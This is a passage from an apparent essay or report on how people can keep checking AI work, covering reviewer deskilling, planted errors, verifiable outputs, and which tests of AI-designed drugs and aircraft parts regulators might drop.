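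Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The losses came mainly in tasks where people chose between options. The combination tended to do better in tasks where people created something, such as a text.

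The benchmark is demanding because a firm may not know in advance whether its people or its AI will do better. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, the experiment with consultants discussed earlier, found that AI improved work on some tasks and worsened it on others that seemed about as difficult. Averages also hide what matters most in safety work, because a reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be well worth having if they stop one disaster. An engineer who doubts a design usually sends it back for another look, so a false alarm takes time but does not necessarily make the design worse.

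Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and colleagues tested radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was better than about three-quarters of the radiologists, but those who could see its predictions did about as well on average as those who couldn't, according to Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*. The radiologists changed their assessments in response to the AI, but less than they should have. They also treated its prediction as new evidence, though it came largely from the same image they had just read. This double-counting hurt them most when the AI was uncertain.

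Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, used a fact-checking experiment to look for the best way to divide work between people and AI. People made less effort when the AI was confident, and they gave its predictions too little weight because they were overconfident in their own judgement. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best policy was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and to give people the rest, along with its predictions. Nearly all of the benefit came from automating the confident cases, and showing people the AI's predictions on the others added almost nothing.

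This policy depends on the AI being unsure when it is likely to be wrong. Nobody would look at AlphaFold's high-confidence mistakes, for example.

### Skills that people stop using

People who rely on a machine may also lose the ability to check it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help them spot polyps, growths in the bowel. In the three months before they had the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a polyp that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, when they used AI for some colonoscopies but not others, the rate was 22.4% among patients they examined without it.

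A drop of that size is unlikely to be chance, but the AI may not have caused it. The study compares two periods, and the centres were busier in the second, doing 1,382 colonoscopies, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The doctors may therefore have been more rushed or tired. The patients may also have differed in unrecorded ways. Three months seems a short time for people who had each done over 2,000 colonoscopies to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the AI's signal and watched less closely without it, which would probably be easier to reverse. A trial that gave AI to some doctors at random and regularly tested all of them without it could settle much of this.

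Pilots who rely on automation may lose some mental skills before they lose the ability to fly by hand. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away the usual automation. Their hand-flying was mostly still good, but they had more trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was and working out what had gone wrong when an instrument failed. Those abilities matter more than hand-flying for someone whose job is checking.

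The obvious remedy is to have people do some of the work without AI. *The Institutional Window* (2026) sets out a model of how much they would need to do. The share of cases that people must handle themselves to keep their skill constant is

h = γ / (φ × q + γ)

where q is the AI's error rate, φ is how fast people learn and γ is how fast their skill fades. If φ is ten times γ (an invented figure), people must handle 50% of cases themselves when the AI errs 10% of the time, 91% when it errs 1% of the time and 99% when it errs 0.1% of the time. At that point there is little reason to have the AI.

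The model produces such extreme results because it assumes that people learn only from cases the AI gets wrong. A radiologist surely learns something from reading an X-ray unaided even if the AI would have read it correctly. *The Institutional Window* allows for this in an extension and finds that the required share still rises as the AI improves, unless people learn exactly as much from cases the AI gets right as from those it gets wrong. But if they learn half as much, the share rises only from 15% at an error rate of 10% to 17% at 0.1%.

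Short periods of unaided work may also keep people alert. In 1996 Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy repeated the flight-simulator experiment but gave some people manual control of the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of a session. Afterwards they caught more of the automatic system's failures than those who had never taken over. This single experiment doesn't show how often a professional would need such practice.

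### Planted errors

A firm can avoid the enormous bonus in the contracting paradox by paying the worker for each error caught instead of for correct outputs. At an error rate of 0.1%, it would pay $62,500 per error. A careful worker catches about one error in every 1,250 outputs, so the firm pays an average of $50 an output, which is what the effort is worth. Yin and colleagues' proofs don't rule this out, because they cover only payments that depend on whether the final output is right.

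Software companies already pay outsiders in this way for finding security flaws. But a worker who checks 1,000 outputs carefully still has a 45% chance of earning nothing, and large rewards attract bad claims. The open-source project curl, whose software transfers data over the internet, ended its reward scheme in January 2026 after a flood of worthless reports, many of them produced with AI.

Planting errors makes the rewards much steadier. Suppose the firm puts a known error into 2% of outputs and pays $3,125 for each one the worker finds. A careful worker finds about 16 of the 20 planted errors in 1,000 outputs and earns $50,000, again $50 an output, while a worker who checks nothing earns nothing. The cost stays the same however good the machine becomes, because the payments don't depend on the machine's own error rate. Yin and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

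The same planted errors also make errors less rare for the reviewer. At a real error rate of 0.1%, a reviewer would normally see one error in 1,000 outputs. With planted errors included, the reviewer sees about one in 48 and has reason to expect that the next output might be wrong.

Planted errors also let a firm measure its reviewers' detection rate, the share of errors they catch. Natural errors are too rare for this. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of a sample of 100 items with only 2 defects, where missing one changes the measured rate by 50 percentage points. If a reviewer finds 80 of 100 planted errors, the firm knows the rate to within about 8 points.

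Airports have used planted errors for decades. Software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. Laboratory work gives the idea some support. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) tried several ways to stop people missing rare targets, and most failed. But people missed fewer rare targets after short bursts of searching in which targets were common and they got feedback on every answer.

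Results at real airports are less encouraging. In 2015, undercover investigators got fake weapons and explosives past American screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, according to ABC News, although the screeners had been seeing planted images for years. This shows that good results on planted images wouldn't prove that an airport catches real threats, but it isn't a fair test of the X-ray software because the investigators also tested body searches.

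The main difficulty is making planted errors realistic. If workers can recognise the planted errors, they will look only for those. Yin and colleagues suggest altering the AI's output slightly or reusing its past mistakes, and they argue that a worker can't recognise a genuine old mistake without doing the check. But a new version of the AI may make new kinds of mistakes. They report that their method cuts the budget needed for some data-labelling work by 70% to 80%, but they simulated the workers with a formula for effort instead of observing real ones.

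To plant an error in the design of an aircraft part or a drug, somebody would also have to invent a plausible flaw and make sure it never reached production. Putting the flaw into a dummy design would be safer than altering a real one. This work takes expert time, so planting errors is easiest for firms that already have a stock of past mistakes, as most software companies do.

### Work that is easier to check

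Another remedy is to make each check easier. In the illustration, cutting the cost of a check from $50 to $25 halves every bonus in the table.

An AI's explanation can help people catch its mistakes, but only if it makes the answer easier to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, had people solve mazes with advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong. In hard mazes, people who could see the AI's proposed route followed bad advice less often than people who saw only its answer. Tracing a route takes much less effort than solving the maze. In easy mazes, where people could quickly check the answer themselves, seeing the route made little difference.

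Training an AI system to get more answers right can make its work harder to check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. People with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes judging its solutions as they had judging those of a less heavily trained version. When the researchers also rewarded the model for solutions that a weaker AI could check, people found its solutions easier to judge, but its accuracy improved less. A developer who wants people to keep checking may have to accept a somewhat less capable machine.

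## Which tests of an AI-designed drug could be dropped?

Most checking of a new drug happens in laboratories, animals and patients, so a drug company would save little by cutting only its human reviewers. The large savings would come from dropping tests. That makes sense only where a model can predict the test's result, and AI models are much closer to this for some tests than for others.

### The record of AI-designed drugs

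As of October 2026, the FDA had not approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The most closely watched candidate is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's lung drug, now in phase 3. In June 2025, Insilico published results in *Nature Medicine* from its phase 2a trial, a small early test of safety and effect. Doctors at 22 sites in China gave 71 patients either a placebo or the drug on one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks, with 17 or 18 patients in each group.

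On average, patients who took 60 mg once a day could breathe out 98 millilitres more air at the end of the trial than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less, according to Insilico's account in *AI Meets IPF*, published by Springer Nature Communities. A gain of about 80 millilitres is enough to matter to a patient, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*.

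The trial was too small to establish a gain of that size. The 95% confidence interval for the 60 mg group runs from 11 to 186 millilitres. A rough calculation from the two groups' intervals puts the difference between the groups anywhere from slightly below zero to about 250 millilitres. One placebo patient's lung capacity differed by more than 600 millilitres between two measurements taken before treatment. In a group of 17, an error of that size in one patient moves the average by about 35 millilitres.

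*A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists side effects including rare cases of liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium. According to AJMC, the investigators called for longer trials in larger and more varied groups. The phase 3 trial should provide much better evidence, but its main results aren't due until about October 2029.

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, is much further along. In two phase 3 trials, about 70% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. In a head-to-head trial against Sotyktu, an approved pill that blocks the same protein, more than 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, over 2.5 times the rate on Sotyktu, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*. Takeda says the FDA has accepted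 the application and should decide in the first quarter of 2027.

Zasocitinib may therefore become the first "AI-designed" drug that the FDA approves. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it by combining physics simulations with machine learning, but Peter Tummino, who runs research there, said "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use". According to IntuitionLabs, the work began around 2016 and aimed at a protein that researchers had already validated as a target.

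Nobody has an official count, because FDA approval records don't classify drugs by whether AI helped to discover them, as IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) points out. Five drugs that often appear under the label show how much the role of AI varies:

| Drug | Condition | What AI or machine learning did | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib | Lung scarring | Picked the target and designed the molecule | Phase 3 |
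| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | Helped assess over 13,000 compounds for a known target | FDA review |
| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | Optimised an antibody | Phase 3 |
| Mprosevir | COVID-19 | Cut over 100 candidates to nine, then helped improve the chosen one | Conditional approval in China |
| REC-4881 | Growths in the bowel | Matched another company's drug to a new disease | Phase 1b/2 |

Together, the five drugs have one approval and a promising late-stage record, but rentosertib is the only one whose target and molecule both came from AI. There have also been failures. Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS never got past phase 1, and Recursion, which is developing REC-4881, cut other drugs from its pipeline after disappointing results, according to PharmaVoice.

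Success rates by phase have the same problem of definition, and they are based on few drugs. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had succeeded in phase 1 and 4 of 10 in phase 2, compared with usual rates of about 70% and 33%. With only ten drugs, the 95% confidence interval for the phase 2 rate runs from 12% to 74%.

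More recently, companies built around AI moved 45% of their drugs on from phase 2, compared with 29% across the industry, according to PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion*, which describes the data as limited. If the 45% were 9 drugs out of 20, companies with the industry's 29% rate would do at least as well by chance nearly 10% of the time. Companies also decide whether to move their own drugs on, and a small company with few other products may do so on weaker results.

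The early evidence fits the expectation that good design can help a molecule pass the safety tests of phase 1, but can't make it succeed in phase 2 if the idea about the disease is wrong.

### Chemists' review and laboratory tests

Before anyone makes a molecule, chemists look for signs that it will be unstable, hard to manufacture or toxic. To replace them, a model would have to predict which of their objections would prove right. Software already catches many familiar problems, and laboratory tests quickly expose most of what it misses. Companies therefore risk little if they stop having chemists review every molecule.

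The choice of target is different, because a mistake there may not show up until phase 2, after years of work. Tummino says Nimbus uses AI to summarise research on possible targets but leaves the final choice to scientists (*Integrating AI as a Human-Guided Tool in Translational Science*, a Nimbus-sponsored interview in The Scientist).

Laboratory tests, or assays, measure how tightly a molecule binds to its target, what else it binds to, whether it harms cells and how quickly liver enzymes break it down. Models predict some of these results well enough for companies to skip many assays. The team behind Mprosevir started with a library of 49 billion compounds and used a laboratory method to find more than 100 candidates. An AI model cut these to nine within days, and six of the nine were highly active, according to Global Times' *China’s first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing*.

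This result doesn't show how many good molecules the model rejected. But the company needed only one good molecule, so wrongly rejecting others probably didn't matter much. Accepting a bad one meant running an extra assay. Mistakes at this stage aren't serious as long as people still test the finalists, and skipping those few assays would save very little.

### Animal studies

Researchers use animal studies to look for organ damage, harm to unborn offspring and other effects that a dish of cells can't show, and to help choose a safe first dose for people. A model that replaced these studies would have to predict how a whole body reacts, including reactions nobody expected.

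A replacement for animal studies has to catch at least as many toxic effects as they do, but it doesn't have to be perfect, because animal studies miss many themselves. Olson and colleagues (2000) looked at 150 drugs that had proved toxic in people and found that 71% of the toxicities had also shown up in animal studies. In 2006, six men in London suffered organ failure after taking an experimental antibody called TGN1412, at a dose 500 times smaller than one that animals had tolerated.

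Some replacements for animal tests are physical tests on human cells. Ewart and colleagues (2022) tested 27 drugs on chips lined with human liver cells. The chips flagged 87% of the drugs known to injure people's livers and raised no false alarms. This is good evidence for one organ and a small set of drugs. It also suggests that companies will often replace an animal test with a better laboratory test, and use AI to help interpret the result, rather than rely on a prediction alone.

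### Finding the dose

In phase 1, researchers give a few volunteers a low dose, wait, and give the next group more. This stage catches toxic doses and drugs that the body absorbs or clears in unexpected ways. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* describes a phase 1 trial of rentosertib in 78 healthy people.

Companies already use models to predict how much of a drug will reach its target. Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry* describes one such calculation, which predicted that zasocitinib would block about 91% of its target's activity over a day, compared with 24% for the usual dose of Sotyktu. Zasocitinib also did better in the later head-to-head trial. But its predicted blocking was nearly four times Sotyktu's, while its rate of completely clear skin was about 2.5 times as high, so a prediction of how well a drug blocks a protein isn't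 a prediction of how much it will help patients.

A good model could let researchers raise the dose in larger steps. Suppose they start at 5 mg and want to reach 320 mg. Doubling the dose each time takes seven groups of volunteers, and quadrupling it takes four. If the model is wrong and the highest safe dose is 100 mg, the first group to exceed it would get 160 mg under the slower plan and 320 mg under the faster one. The faster plan would probably save only a few months, because phase 1 is short. Larger steps are hard to justify unless the model has already predicted human doses well for many similar drugs.

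Dropping human trials altogether is further off. Fiona Marshall, who runs biomedical research at Novartis, thinks AI could eventually take five years off drug discovery but can't bypass human safety trials (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Inside Big Pharma and VC’s big bet on AI*).

### Trials of whether the drug works

Phase 2 and 3 trials identify drugs that act on their target as designed but don't help patients. To replace these trials, a model would have to predict the course of a disease in people who take a drug nobody has taken before. Models are further from doing this than from replacing any other test, partly because there is so little data to train them on. A laboratory can take a week to measure how thousands of molecules bind to a protein, but a trial takes years to measure one drug's effect on patients.

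In August 2026, Wendy Netter Epstein, a law professor, and Sarfaraz Niazi, a developer of biological drugs, argued that AI does little to shorten the work of proving that drugs help patients, though they accept that it may make promising molecules much easier to find. Their article for the Petrie-Flom Center, a health-law centre at Harvard, *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, responded to Anthropic's claim that its tools could help researchers design drugs ten times faster.

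A rough calculation supports them. If a drug takes 12 years to reach the market and the first four are spent finding the molecule, a tenfold speed-up in discovery saves 3.6 years. The other eight years remain, and more candidates will compete for the same patients, trial sites and FDA reviewers.

Epstein and Niazi want the FDA to drop some trials. They propose that regulators state which uncertainty each major requirement is meant to resolve, and accept any evidence good enough to resolve it. Laboratory comparisons of biosimilars, which are near copies of existing biological drugs, can be so detailed that another trial of effectiveness adds little. But if an Alzheimer's drug works in a way nobody has tested in people, only a trial can show whether patients get better.

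Many AI-designed drugs will fall between these examples. Zasocitinib was a new molecule, but trials of Sotyktu had already shown that blocking the same protein helps people with psoriasis, so a regulator might have had little doubt that zasocitinib would work. Its effect turned out to be so large that a trial with 30 patients on the drug and 30 on placebo would almost certainly have detected it. But even a perfect prediction that zasocitinib works wouldn't have removed the need for most of the nearly 3,000 patients in the trials behind Takeda's application, because they were there for other reasons, such as measuring side effects, comparing zasocitinib with other drugs and seeing whether the benefit lasted.

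Models can already make some trials smaller without replacing them. In 2022, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) accepted a method from the company Unlearn in which a model predicts how each patient would do on placebo. Researchers then take these predictions into account when they compare the groups. If the predictions have a correlation of r with the real outcomes, then

patients needed = N × (1 − r²)

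where N is the number of patients needed without the model. With a correlation of 0.5, a trial that would have needed 320 patients needs 240. The method is safe because researchers still assign patients to the drug or the placebo at random. If the model predicts badly, the comparison becomes less precise but it doesn't favour the drug. Regulators can accept a model much more readily when its errors can't make a bad drug look good.

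### Monitoring after approval

After approval, doctors and companies report side effects that were too rare or too slow to show up in trials. Suppose a drug causes serious harm in one patient in 10,000. A trial in which 3,000 people take it has only a 26% chance of including at least one case, but among a million users there would be about 100.

A model would have to predict these rare harms in people who are older, sicker or taking more medicines than the trial participants. Checking its predictions would require monitoring many patients, so monitoring is the check it makes least sense to drop. It also matters more if regulators shorten the tests before approval. AI can still do much of the work, such as searching medical records for unusual patterns.

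### Could a dozen successful drugs justify skipping steps?

In a 2026 interview on the 20VC podcast, *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on Why AGI is Bigger than the Industrial Revolution*, Demis Hassabis proposed a way for regulators to decide when to drop a test. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind and founded Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design drugs. First, a number of AI-designed drugs would have to get through the whole process. Regulators would then have enough data to back-test the models by comparing their predictions with what happened. Hassabis said that "maybe 10 further years" after that, regulators could trust the predictions enough to skip some steps, such as animal tests and the gradual increase in doses. He didn't propose dropping the trials that show whether a drug works.

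Accounts differ on how many drugs he had in mind. The news site Hvylya quotes him as saying "maybe a dozen or so", while a transcript on the website Versolexis has "a few dozen or so".

Neither 12 successes in 12 attempts nor 36 in 36 would prove much on its own. At 95% confidence, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22% after the first record and 8% after the second, using the exact calculation that the 3/n rule approximates.

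The real record would also include failures. At the usual success rates, between about 170 and 210 drugs would have to enter human trials for 12 to get through all three phases. Even if AI doubled the odds, around 80 or 90 would fail. Regulators would learn more by including these failures in the back-test, because a model that rated every molecule safe and effective would score perfectly on 12 approved drugs.

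Every drug that reaches people has already passed animal tests, so its success can't show whether the model would have caught the molecules that those tests ruled out. Regulators would need the model's predictions for those molecules too. Suppose 300 candidates go into animal studies, 60 turn out to be toxic and the model had flagged all 60. The upper bound on the share of toxic molecules it misses is then about 5%. Even then, the record would show only that the model can predict results in animals, and it could miss the same harms to people that animal tests miss.

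Hassabis has a good reply to the simple arithmetic, which is that each drug tests many predictions. A model may have predicted how tightly the molecule binds, how well it dissolves, how long it stays in the blood and whether it harms the liver. If 12 drugs each test 50 predictions and all 600 are right, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.5%, instead of the 22% we get by counting each drug as one test.

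The figure of 0.5% would be too optimistic, because predictions about the same molecule can share a mistake. More importantly, each drug still provides only one test of whether the idea about the disease was right, and zasocitinib hardly tests this because its target was already known. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* similarly treats rentosertib's progress as support for the particular methods Insilico used on a well-characterised target.

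The reply therefore works well for the small predictions, but laboratories can test these without waiting for approvals. A dozen approvals are far too few to judge predictions about whether a drug will help patients.

Another difficulty is that models change faster than drugs get approved. Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020, about seven years before the FDA's expected decision, and few companies will still be using the same software by then. Regulators could test a new model on old trials, but it may have learned the results from its training data. It would be better for companies to file a model's predictions with the regulator before each test, whether or not the candidate succeeds. Boeing's Edward Tinoco did something similar with his drag predictions.

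Isomorphic can't yet contribute much to a long record of success. *AI designed drugs in trials this year, says Google DeepMind chief* (Ranger, 2025) reports that in January 2025 Hassabis expected the company to have drugs in trials by the end of that year, but a year later it had none in trials.

### What regulators accept now

The FDA issued draft guidance in January 2025 on AI models that companies use to support drug applications. A company would state the question it wants to answer and exactly what the model will do, which the FDA calls the "context of use". It would then assess the risk, plan and run tests of the model, document the results and decide whether the model is good enough for that use. A model that passes for one use would not be automatically approved for another.

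The risk depends on how much the model influences a decision and how much harm a wrong decision could do. In one of the FDA's examples, a model alone decides which trial participants can go home without being watched for a life-threatening reaction, so the risk is high. In another, a model checks how much liquid is in each vial, and the risk is lower because the factory also tests vials before releasing them. Under this approach, a company that wants to drop those factory tests needs much stronger evidence that the model is reliable.

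*AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) notes that the guidance leaves out AI that companies use in early discovery. The EMA took a similar view in a 2024 paper, reasoning that a poor model at that stage mainly hurts the company using it. Stricter standards apply if the company later uses the results as evidence in an application. The FDA and EMA have since published ten joint principles for AI in drug development, according to PYMNTS.

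Regulators have already let AI replace some human checking in drug trials. In trials for a fatty liver disease called MASH, three pathologists commonly read each biopsy and agree on a score. In March 2025 the EMA accepted an AI tool called AIM-NASH that scores the biopsy, with only one pathologist needed to verify the score. The EMA had found that the tool's results varied less than those of the three pathologists. The FDA qualified the tool that December.

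The rules have changed most for animal testing. A US law passed in 2022 lets companies support an application for human trials with cell tests or computer models instead of animal studies. In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to make animal studies the exception within three to five years, starting with antibodies. That is a sensible place to start, because many antibodies are so specific to human proteins that animal tests predict their effects in people poorly, as TGN1412 showed. Companies still test most small molecules, such as rentosertib, in two animal species. European law requires researchers to use an alternative to animals where regulators recognise one, but the EMA still expects animal data for most new drugs.

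It is uncertain how quickly the FDA will go further. In February 2026, Singh still described its AI guidance as a draft. In July, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that turnover among the agency's leaders had put the pace of its AI plans in doubt.

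## Which checks on an AI-designed aircraft could be dropped?

Aviation lets calculations replace tests more than medicine does, because metal parts are easier to predict than patients. A manufacturer can already skip some physical tests if its analysis is reliable enough, and can skip checking a software tool's output if the tool itself is reliable enough. The same rules could reduce the checks on an AI-designed part, but the designer's record of good designs counts for little under them.

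When a manufacturer has shown that its design meets a regulation, the FAA's engineers or authorised staff at the manufacturer make a "finding of compliance". Collecting the evidence is slow. Stanford aerospace professor Juan Alonso told Keith Button for a 2022 *Aerospace America* article that the flight manoeuvres alone usually take 12 to 18 months.

A better safety record doesn't automatically lead to less testing. Flying became much safer between the 1970s and the 1990s, yet the time from launching an airliner programme to certification grew by about a year, to between four and five years. The National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) attributes the increase mainly to more regulations and more ground and flight testing.

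### What AI designs now

The label "AI-designed" is as loose in aerospace as it is in medicine. In December 2024 the Dubai company LEAP 71 fired a small rocket engine whose shape came from its program Noyron. Unlike a model that learns from data, Noyron uses formulas and rules that engineers wrote. The company checked the design by building and running the engine, which is reasonable when nobody is on board and a failure destroys only a test engine.

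Generative-design software shapes brackets and other parts, and coding agents can write flight software. Because certification still depends heavily on manual work, *AI aided Document Framework for Certification of Novel Aircraft Propulsion Systems* (Stoppa, 2025) uses language models to track the regulations that apply to a new kind of engine. Alonso expected machine learning to take until about 2027 to 2032 to improve airflow simulation. He wanted engineers to use it to correct their existing physical models rather than replace them.

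### Replacing a strength test

US rules require manufacturers to test the strength of an aircraft's structure unless analysis has proved reliable for that kind of structure. It must carry the largest load expected in service without harmful permanent bending, and a higher "ultimate" load, normally 1.5 times as large, without failing. The FAA's *Proof of Structure* (2014) sorts structures by how closely they resemble ones that people have already tested:

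| Category | Compared with tested designs | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New | Significantly different shape, layout or material | Analysis and new strength tests |
| Similar new | Similar or comparable | Analysis, old tests and a few new ones |
| Derivative | Nearly identical, including the stresses | Analysis and old tests |

The old tests may be enough if an aircraft gets heavier and its maker thickens some parts and enlarges the fasteners, but changing the spacing of the ribs in a wing may require new tests. The FAA also considers how badly a failure would affect the aircraft.

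The FAA considers finite-element analysis of complex structures reliable only when full-scale tests have validated it. (Engineers misapplied this method on the Sleipner A platform.) When a test result differs from the prediction, the manufacturer should find out why, even if the structure held, because whatever made the prediction wrong could also affect the next calculation.

Suppose generative-design software produces a branching bracket made from an alloy the manufacturer hasn't used before. This is probably a new structure, so somebody will have to load it in a test rig. A slightly thicker version the following year might not need a test.

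Tests on the software's earlier brackets could exempt a new one from testing if they covered a wide range of shapes and loads. Engineers could then argue that a new bracket within that range was similar to the tested ones. A record of 3,000 successful brackets would not be enough by itself, so a company that wanted to test less later would benefit from choosing early tests that cover the range, including shapes it never meant to sell.

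### Replacing a flight test

Certification by analysis, which uses analysis to reduce certification testing, is still a small part of aircraft certification. Engineers from Boeing, Airbus, NASA and the German Aerospace Center write in *Challenge Problem Overview for the Certification by Analysis Uncertainty Quantification Discussion Group* (Bekemeyer, Geisbauer and colleagues, 2025) that certification is "fundamentally built upon physical testing".

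The standard example is an antenna under a smooth cover on top of the fuselage. Manufacturers have certified large antenna installations by analysis since the early 2000s. The FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept airflow simulation to show that the cover won't make a certified aircraft vibrate. EASA asks for a program that solves the full equations of airflow with a good model of turbulence.

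To skip a test, an applicant has to show that the simulation is accurate enough in conditions where nobody has compared it with a test. This means checking that the program solves its equations correctly, comparing its results with measurements from conditions that have been tested, and estimating how far off it could be in the untested ones. The last step is the hardest, and Alonso said in 2022 that none of the research on it was "ready for prime time".

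An invented example shows why the size of a simulation's error matters. A wing must withstand 3.75 g, and a simulation predicts that it will break at 4.2 g. If the simulation's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5%, the chance that the real wing is too weak is about 1.6%. If the standard deviation is 2%, the chance is about 1 in 24 million. Alonso thinks passengers should expect 99.9999% to 99.99999% certainty that an aircraft meets a safety threshold. Only the simulation with the 2% standard deviation would be good enough by that standard.

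The one-in-24-million figure for an 11% error depends heavily on the assumption that errors follow a bell curve. Fifty comparisons with test data can show that errors are typically around 2%, but not that an 11% error is so rare.

Bekemeyer and colleagues have set a public exercise to develop better methods. Teams calculate the loads on an antenna cover about 3 metres long, at speeds up to Mach 0.96, and are due to report in January 2027. They have to say how confident they are that the cover meets the rules, but the exercise doesn't set a required level of confidence because industry and regulators have yet to agree on one.

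Simulation has most trouble near a stall, where air separates from the wing. Alonso said the usual method's prediction of a wing's maximum lift could differ by 10% to 15% from that of a more detailed method. If the true maximum is that much lower than predicted, the aircraft must fly about 5% to 8% faster to stay up, because lift grows with the square of speed. The more detailed method has since improved, but a NASA (2025) workshop found that it needed more work before it could match certification flight tests.

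Flight tests can be dangerous. In April 2011 a Gulfstream G650 stalled during a take-off test in New Mexico and crashed, killing all four people on board. US investigators concluded that a simulation could have shown beforehand that the planned take-off speed was too low. Boeing's Rob Gregg told Button that simulation might eventually replace half of the conditions that pilots now test, and could cover combinations of failures too dangerous to try in the air. Moving from flight tests to simulation may therefore add some checks that nobody could do before.

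### Tools whose output nobody checks

Aviation software has a separate industry standard, DO-178C, which regulators accept. Under it, a manufacturer assigns each program a level based on what could happen if it fails, with Level A for software whose failure could be catastrophic. Programmers must trace the code to written requirements, and at Level A the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

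If a tool lets a manufacturer skip or automate any of the required work and nobody verifies its output, the tool itself needs qualification. The companion standard DO-330 sets five tool qualification levels (TQLs), with TQL-1 the strictest:

| Worst effect of a software failure | Tool that writes the software | Checking tool that also justifies dropping other work | Tool that only automates a check |
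|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (Level A) | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| Hazardous (Level B) | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| Major (Level C) | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Minor (Level D) | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A tool that checks aircraft software needs much less evidence than a tool that writes it, because it can miss a defect but can't introduce one.

Airbus uses a qualified code generator called SCADE for flight-control software. Engineers check the input diagrams and can skip much of the checking of the generated code. Manufacturers rarely qualify compilers, because they test the compiled program anyway.

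A learned model would be very hard to qualify as a tool that writes Level A software. The developer of such a tool, classed as TQL-1, must state what it should do and trace its code to those requirements, but nobody can say which of a language model's billions of numbers meets which requirement. Measuring how much of the model the tests exercise doesn't help either, because almost any input runs nearly all of its arithmetic. A few tests could therefore "cover" the model while trying almost none of its behaviour. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* describes the same problem for AI in aircraft systems, where normal practice assumes a designer who can explain every aspect of the design.

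DO-178C and DO-330 allow some credit for past use, but the manufacturer has to show that the earlier use was similar, that the product has stayed the same or changed in a controlled way, and that people recorded its problems. These conditions will be hard to meet for an AI model that its developer replaces every few months.

Simulation tools can also gain credit from wide use, much as popular compilers do. EASA specialist Willem Doeland told Button that tools used by many aerospace companies are probably well vetted, and that he saw more risk of bugs in a company's private software. By that reasoning, a widely used AI model should deserve more trust than a private one, at least for mistakes users can see.

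A manufacturer can use an AI system to write software without qualifying the system, as long as all the usual checks are done on the software. The manufacturer then saves time on writing the software but not on verifying it. DO-330 doesn't apply to software that designs a bracket, because a bracket isn't software and is covered by the structural rules.

### Why airliners are reliable

Tests alone can't show that an aircraft system will fail less than once in a billion hours. John Downer, who studies the sociology of technology at the University of Bristol, argues in *Rational Accidents* (2024) that calculations can't show it either. He made the argument more briefly in an earlier paper, *The Aviation Paradox* (2017).

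Engineers get very low failure rates on paper by installing backups. If two parts each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a flight, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million. But if just 1% of a part's failures also disable the other, the chance rises to about 1 in a million. To trust the smaller number, engineers would have to know they had thought of nearly every way both parts could fail together.

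Tests also differ from real flying in ways that are hard to judge. To see whether an engine can survive hitting birds, engineers run it at full power and fire freshly killed birds into it from a cannon. They have argued for years about which birds to use, how many, and how fast to fire them.

Even so, airliners are about as reliable as the calculations predict. Downer argues that this is because regulators rely less on the calculations than they appear to. They know how earlier aircraft performed, judge that the changes won't make things worse, and assume the new aircraft will be about as reliable. This works because manufacturers change airliners slowly and learn from failures. Boeing, for example, keeps a volume of lessons from aircraft in service, which its designers use when they plan a new one.

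If Downer is right, a radically new aircraft can't inherit this reliability, whoever designs it. His main example is Concorde, which he considers at least ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners. It made about 50,000 flights and had one fatal crash, in 2000. One crash is weak evidence, though. If Concorde's true rate had been one fatal crash per million flights, there would still have been about a 5% chance of at least one crash in 50,000 flights.

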